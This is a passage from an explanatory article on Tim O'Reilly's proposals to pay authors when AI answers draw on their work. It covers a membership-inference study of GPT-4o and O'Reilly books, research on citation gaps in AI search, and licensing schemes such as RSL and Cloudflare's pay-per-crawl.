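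Even a complete victory in court would not get authors paid in the way O'Reilly wants. Courts can award damages for infringement, but an answer that takes only facts from a book usually doesn't infringe. O'Reilly Answers pays royalties for such answers anyway. To get such royalties from other AI companies, authors would need contracts or new legislation.

### Did OpenAI train on paywalled O'Reilly books?

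O'Reilly has also tried to find out whether OpenAI used his company's books without a licence. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 34 of the books. O'Reilly Media offers part of each book as a free preview and keeps the rest behind a paywall. If a model recognized the paywalled text, OpenAI might have trained on material it had no permission to use.

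The test is a form of membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. For each question, Rosenblat and colleagues gave the model four passages of about 120 words, one from an O'Reilly book and three paraphrases of it by another AI model, and asked it to choose the original. Because models sometimes favour a position such as "A", the researchers repeated each question with the passages in all 24 possible orders. They calculated how often the model chose correctly and averaged the results for each book.

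A high score isn't enough to show that a model trained on a book. GPT-4o is good at telling human writing from an AI paraphrase. It chose correctly 78% of the time even for books that came out after its training data ended, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. So the researchers asked whether it did even better on older books, which OpenAI could have trained it on.

They measured the difference with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one, counting ties as half. Suppose two older books score 90% and 80%, and two newer ones score 85% and 70%. The older book scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A result of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means that every older book scores higher than every newer one.

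For paywalled text, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82, which means the older book scored higher in roughly 78 of the 95 possible pairings of 19 older books with 5 newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model, was close to chance at 0.54, as was GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, at 0.56.

GPT-4o's result is very uncertain because it rests on only five newer books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Still, it held up in several checks. When the researchers randomly shuffled which books counted as older and newer, they got a result at least as high only 1.4% of the time. Leaving out any one book gave a result between 0.79 and 0.87. The effect also remained when they used paraphrases from two other AI models. GPT-4o Mini's low score is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was only responding to changes in writing over time, but a smaller model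 may also retain less of its training data.

#### Problems with the comparison

When O'Reilly announced the study in April 2025, he wrote that GPT-4o seemed to recognize more of the paywalled text than of the free previews. The AUROC for the previews was lower, at 0.64. But most preview text comes from the beginnings of chapters, which differ in style from what follows. In the revised study, Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one. The free passages scored slightly higher, 0.80 to 0.74, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers now treat the gap between free and paywalled text as a secondary finding and don't claim that the paywall explains it.

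They also found a problem with two of the five newer books. O'Reilly Media had put draft chapters of *Building Green Software* and *Deciphering Data Architectures* on its platform before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so OpenAI could have trained on books that the researchers were using as examples of unseen text. That would make the measured difference too small, and leaving out *Building Green Software* raises the combined result for free and paywalled text from 0.79 to 0.86. But the overlap also leaves only three of the newer books as reliable controls, which is very few for an accusation this serious.

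The study makes it more likely that GPT-4o trained on text from some of these books, but it can't show where OpenAI got the text. All the tested books were in LibGen, the pirate library. The training data could also have included excerpts quoted on other websites or pasted into chats by users. O'Reilly called the result evidence of "a clear violation of our terms of use", but the result isn't enough to establish that. If OpenAI used a pirated copy, it might have infringed copyright without visiting O'Reilly's platform or agreeing to its terms.

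O'Reilly has an interest in the result. He runs the company that publishes the books, he helped design the study, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of it. The researchers disclose these connections and have released their code and numerical results, but copyright prevents them from sharing most of the text.

O'Reilly and his co-authors say the study's findings support formal licensing markets for training content. That fits his view that private work needs a licence, but it means "pay for the output, not the training" applies less generally than it sounds.

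Membership inference is unlikely to show whom to pay under such licences. As models get better at spotting human writing, they will pick the original almost every time, whether or not they have seen it. The researchers estimate that the test could stop working on individual passages once a model correctly picks the original more than 96% of the time for text it has not seen. Developers' records of their training data would be much more useful.

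### A cheque and a hat tip

The lawsuit against Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers access to evidence about the pirated libraries the company had downloaded, so the authors didn't have to rely on a quiz. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and authors and publishers often share the money. Stellman, who writes programming books for O'Reilly Media, expects his cheque for around $9,000 to come from this settlement.

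The amount doesn't depend on how often Claude uses what it learned from a book, so a popular programming guide and a forgotten one qualify for the same basic sum. The payment also doesn't require Claude to name the authors. In the title of his September 2026 essay, Stellman asks for just a hat tip, an informal credit to the person who supplied an idea. A hat tip would cost an AI company far less than a royalty, and nobody would have to calculate Stellman's share of the answer, but the company would still need to know that the answer drew on his work.

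## Can the scheme work outside O'Reilly's own platform?

Before it built Answers, O'Reilly Media already had most of what it needed to pay authors for AI answers. It knew who owned every book in its library, it had contracts with the authors and publishers, and subscribers were already paying the fees that fund royalties. The company also runs the software that picks the sources, so it can track their use itself. An AI company that answers questions from the open web may use a page whose owner it has never dealt with, and the owner may never find out.

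### Matching outputs to their owners

In 2024, O'Reilly's model for use beyond his own platform was YouTube's Content ID, which compares every upload with recordings that owners have submitted. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, runs ads on it for the owner's benefit, or reports how many people watch it, depending on the owner's instructions. The uploader sometimes gets a share of the ad money, but not if someone else owns the part of the video that earns it, such as the song in a dance video.

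An AI version of Content ID would compare a model's output with a database of existing works. It could detect when a chatbot reproduces text from *Harry Potter*, but a new song in Taylor Swift's style contains none of her recordings, so there is no copy to find. Software can only measure how similar the song is to others, and payments based on similarity could go mostly to Swift's imitators. If Swift's recording scores 0.95 for similarity, 99 imitations score 0.90 each, and payments are proportional to the scores, Swift gets about $1 of every $100.

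Paying only the closest match doesn't fix this, because an AI song could sound slightly more like a copycat than like Swift. The system could favour whoever recorded first, but Swift learned from older singers too, and they could make the same claim. O'Reilly left the question open. The problem matters less on his own platform, where the company and its partner publishers decide what goes into the library. On an open platform, people could use AI to turn out thousands of near copies of a popular work to collect royalties.

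### Counting the pages behind an answer

The scheme should be easier to apply to a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, because its software can log the pages it finds. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, Yang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, used such logs to measure the attribution gap, the number of relevant pages a system read minus the number it cited. They analysed 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two AI systems and compare the replies. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 systems made by OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity.

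| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages read, according to the logs | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no search in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no clickable citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The researchers also estimated the gap for a standard question about current affairs with five search results. They multiplied the chance that a system left any page uncited by the number of pages it left out when that happened. For Gemini, a 70.3% chance times about 4.3 pages gives 3.04 uncited pages. Sonar's estimate is similar, at 3.12, but it usually reads ten pages instead of five, so its gap in practice is larger.

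GPT-4o's estimated gap was only 0.18 pages, which is probably too low. OpenAI's logs seem to list little beyond the pages that GPT-4o cites, and 7% of its citations are to pages missing from the logs. A company can improve its score on this measure by disclosing less.

The study also counts answering without a search as exploitation, because the model then relies on what it learned in training. That is hard to defend for every question, since the data includes games and creative writing, and a chatbot can write a limerick without reading a web page. These answers also make the gap harder to interpret, because a system that reads no pages has none to leave uncited. They make up about two-fifths of all the answers with no gap.

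Another weakness is that the researchers treat every page in a log as relevant, although some probably contributed nothing. *A Participatory Content-Aware Web* acknowledges that many pages a system checks may be useless to the reader, and says more citations would probably not be enough.

The comparison between systems answering the same question is more persuasive. For each additional page a system read, it gave between 0.19 and 0.45 more citations, depending on the system. Most of the variation was between versions of the same company's product. One version of Perplexity's Sonar gave 0.44 and another 0.19, so Perplexity could evidently make Sonar cite more of what it reads.

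Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. In February 2026, O'Reilly Media compared its own product with general AI tools on 60 questions. It reports that one in five claims by the leading tools were not supported by a cited source. The company uses the figure in its advertising, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to attach a permanent identifier and a relevance score to every page their systems retrieve. If the companies passed these on with each answer, outsiders could compare the pages a system retrieved with the ones it cited, and publishers could use that information to claim royalties. The researchers say the software for this already exists, but the companies have little reason to publish a record of what they might owe.

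### Asking first

By 2025, O'Reilly was putting more emphasis on getting permission before generating anything. His example was the craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. ChatGPT declined to imitate the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki by name but offered to imitate the studio's style, a distinction O'Reilly considered a legal fig leaf. He thought the system should have checked with Studio Ghibli. He called for a "protocol for copyright", an automated way for an AI system to request permission and for the owner to grant it, refuse it or ask for payment.

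O'Reilly thought existing protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), could be a start. Another, NLWeb, which Microsoft released in May 2025, lets a website answer ordinary-language questions from people or AI agents, using structured data that many sites already publish. A newspaper could use it to answer a chatbot's question from its archive without handing over the archive.

Still, a protocol helps only if AI companies have a reason to use it. OpenAI's model could already imitate Studio Ghibli, so OpenAI didn't need anything from the studio. Owners have more bargaining power when they hold material a model lacks, such as this morning's news or a private database.

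Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives websites a standard way to state their terms. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) announced it that September, with O'Reilly Media and Miso among the supporters. O'Reilly joined its technical steering committee, as did R. V. Guha, one of NLWeb's creators. A publisher adds the terms to its robots.txt file. It can allow free use, ask for credit or charge a subscription, or it can choose one of two ways to charge by use:

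- **Pay-per-crawl** charges an AI company each time its crawler, the software that collects web pages, fetches the content.
- **Pay-per-inference** charges each time an AI application uses the content to generate a response.

A site's earnings can vary widely depending on whether it charges per crawl or per answer. Suppose the price is either one cent per crawl or a tenth of a cent per answer. If a crawler fetches a page once and the AI company uses its copy in 10,000 answers, the site earns one cent charging per crawl and $10 charging per answer. If an agent opens 1,000 pages to find one useful fact, the site earns $10 charging per crawl and a tenth of a cent charging per answer.

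Pay-per-inference applies O'Reilly's principle of paying for output. Pay-per-crawl has the drawback he saw in lump-sum licences, but it is much easier to enforce. The publisher's server can record every crawl, while only the AI company knows how many answers used a page.

Under RSL Collective's *Collective License*, publishers can let AI companies train on their content in exchange for royalties whenever an application uses it to generate a result. That would answer the complaint that training fees are too small and come only once, but it also brings back the problem of tracing an answer to the training data.

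### Who actually pays?

RSL attracted publishers much faster than customers. In January 2026, the collective told a House of Lords committee that it had more than 1,500 supporters. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* lists supporters including The Associated Press, The Guardian and several large internet infrastructure companies, but none of the leading AI developers. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, said in April 2026 that compensation for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero".

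The collective announced its first commercial licensee, Yahoo, on 12 November 2026, 14 months after the launch. Yahoo agreed to pay for content used by Scout, its AI answer tool. By then the collective had renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective and represented more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo is an unusually friendly first customer, since it had supported RSL from the start and had a representative on the steering committee.

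Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on revenue. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, wouldn't say how much. The collective divides the money according to how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab item with the same title, quotes an example in which a publisher might earn less when an AI product uses its content to check a fact than when the product displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press.

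This is close to what O'Reilly proposed, but it isn't clear that it will bring in much money. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. If an answer tool made $100 million a year, publishers would get $15 million to $35 million. Divided equally among 3,000 members, that is roughly $5,000 to $12,000 each, before the collective deducted its costs. This might be a welcome sum for a small blog, but it wouldn't cover a reporter's salary. The publishers would then decide how much to pass on to their writers.

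The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers payment both per crawl and per use. Its *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a system that lets site owners set a price and choose which crawlers must pay it. Its *Pay Per Use* (2026) introduces a service, also in beta, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. The two systems differ in who can check the number of crawls or uses.

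| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who can observe it directly |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly Answers | An answer draws on a work | O'Reilly Media, which pays |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetches a page | Cloudflare and the site owner |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | An AI company uses the content | The AI company, which pays |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Yahoo Scout uses the content | Yahoo, which pays |

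Authors on O'Reilly's platform also have to trust the payer's count. But they have a contract with the company, and the company needs them to write more books. A website without such a relationship would have good reason to want the kind of log that Strauss and colleagues recommend.

Cloudflare can also give AI companies a reason to pay, because a large share of web traffic passes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the company said that from 15 September it would block AI training crawlers and agents from pages with ads, unless the site's owner let them in. This default applies to new sites and to free users who haven't changed their settings. It partly solves the problem of AI companies leaving others to pay for new reporting, since those that don't pay may lose access.

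Another Cloudflare product, the Monetization Gateway, looks a lot like O'Reilly's ask-and-pay protocol. Lohe (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, says that owners will be able to charge for any web page, dataset or MCP tool behind Cloudflare, with software paying in stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. The gateway was in closed beta by October, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*. In Southern's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI already pays for hints about when web pages change. OpenAI uses the hints to time its crawler's return visits, but paying for them is different from paying a royalty on answers.

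Private deals also seem to be moving toward O'Reilly's approach. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports that academic publishers have agreed to give an AI start-up's agents pay-per-use access to 20 million research papers. Those publishers, like O'Reilly Media, have a defined catalogue to sell.

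Smaller publishers may not get such offers. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls the big content deals outliers. He says anyone expecting licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

### Selling expertise to other companies' AI

O'Reilly Media sells businesses a product called Expert Intelligence, which makes the publisher's library available outside its own platform. When an employee asks a question in an AI tool such as Claude or ChatGPT, the tool sends a request to O'Reilly Media's server through MCP. The server searches the publisher's books and courses, and the tool writes an answer that names the authors and links to the passages.

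This weakens the record of use. O'Reilly Media runs every step of Answers, including the writing. With Expert Intelligence, it can count the passages its server supplies, but how they are used depends on another company's model. O'Reilly Media also says the server doesn't store employees' conversations with their AI tools. It could still pay authors for each passage supplied, without knowing whether the passage was used.

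The price is harder to reconcile with paying authors by use. O'Reilly Media offers early customers a flat fee for 12 months of unlimited use by their organisations. It doesn't explain on its product pages how authors share that fee. If the royalties come out of a fixed sum, authors earn less per use as use grows, which may already happen with Answers. The drop could be much larger with this service, because AI agents can make far more requests than a person reading a book.

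In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly (2026) gives an example of what customers might be paying for. Andrew Odewahn, his company's chief technology officer, had built an AI assistant with information about the department's systems. When an engineering manager said the team was overloaded and asked to hire someone, the assistant reviewed the team's work and supported the request. Odewahn then used Expert Intelligence to ask what O'Reilly's experts would say. This time the assistant drew on Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which warns about "toil", the repetitive manual work that grows as computer systems grow. The assistant concluded that another hire would make the problem worse and recommended finding the source of the toil.

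O'Reilly says much of this knowledge was already in the model because AI companies had "more or less pirated" his company's books. He attributes the improvement to telling the model which experts to consult. That suggests people might pay for a trusted selection of sources even when a model has already trained on them, which would help authors whose books AI companies took without permission.

But if the model already knew the book, Odewahn might have got the same advice for free by typing its title. O'Reilly says in the same essay that naming a productivity method can be enough to make ChatGPT organise a task list with it. Google also publishes *Site Reliability Engineering* free online. Odewahn's example is a single anecdote from the company selling the product. A proper test would compare the answers the model gives with no mention of the book, with only its title, and with the retrieved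 passages. It would also check which advice worked best, since a surprising answer isn't necessarily a better one.

### Two judgements from 2024

In June 2024, O'Reilly thought that within 12 months every major AI developer would probably offer copyright holders a machine-readable way to opt out, partly because of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI and Google already let sites block some of their crawlers through robots.txt. But the choice was still crude in January 2026, when the RSL Collective told the Lords that refusing AI summaries could also remove a site from ordinary search results. The Collective compared RSL with 11 other standards and proposals, though it had an interest in making the alternatives look inadequate.

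In July 2026, some crawlers still combined search, training and agent tasks, so Cloudflare planned to block them on pages with ads. Opt-outs had spread, but a site still couldn't always refuse one use without giving up another. O'Reilly's warning that opt-outs were fragile and poorly understood has proved more accurate than his forecast.

He also guessed that AI summaries would produce winners and losers, and that it was "too early for sites to panic or to sue". Google claimed at the time that its summaries sent sites more traffic, but it had published no data to support this. A year later, O'Reilly's own research group reported that Google traffic to *People*'s publisher had halved over four years. This doesn't prove him wrong, because most of that period came before AI summaries were common.

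The advice has still turned out badly. If Boyden is right, most publishers who waited had received almost nothing by April 2026. Two months later, Ponsford (2026) reported in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that publishers were adding search-only contracts to their websites' terms. They planned to bill AI companies for any other use and sue those that didn't pay.
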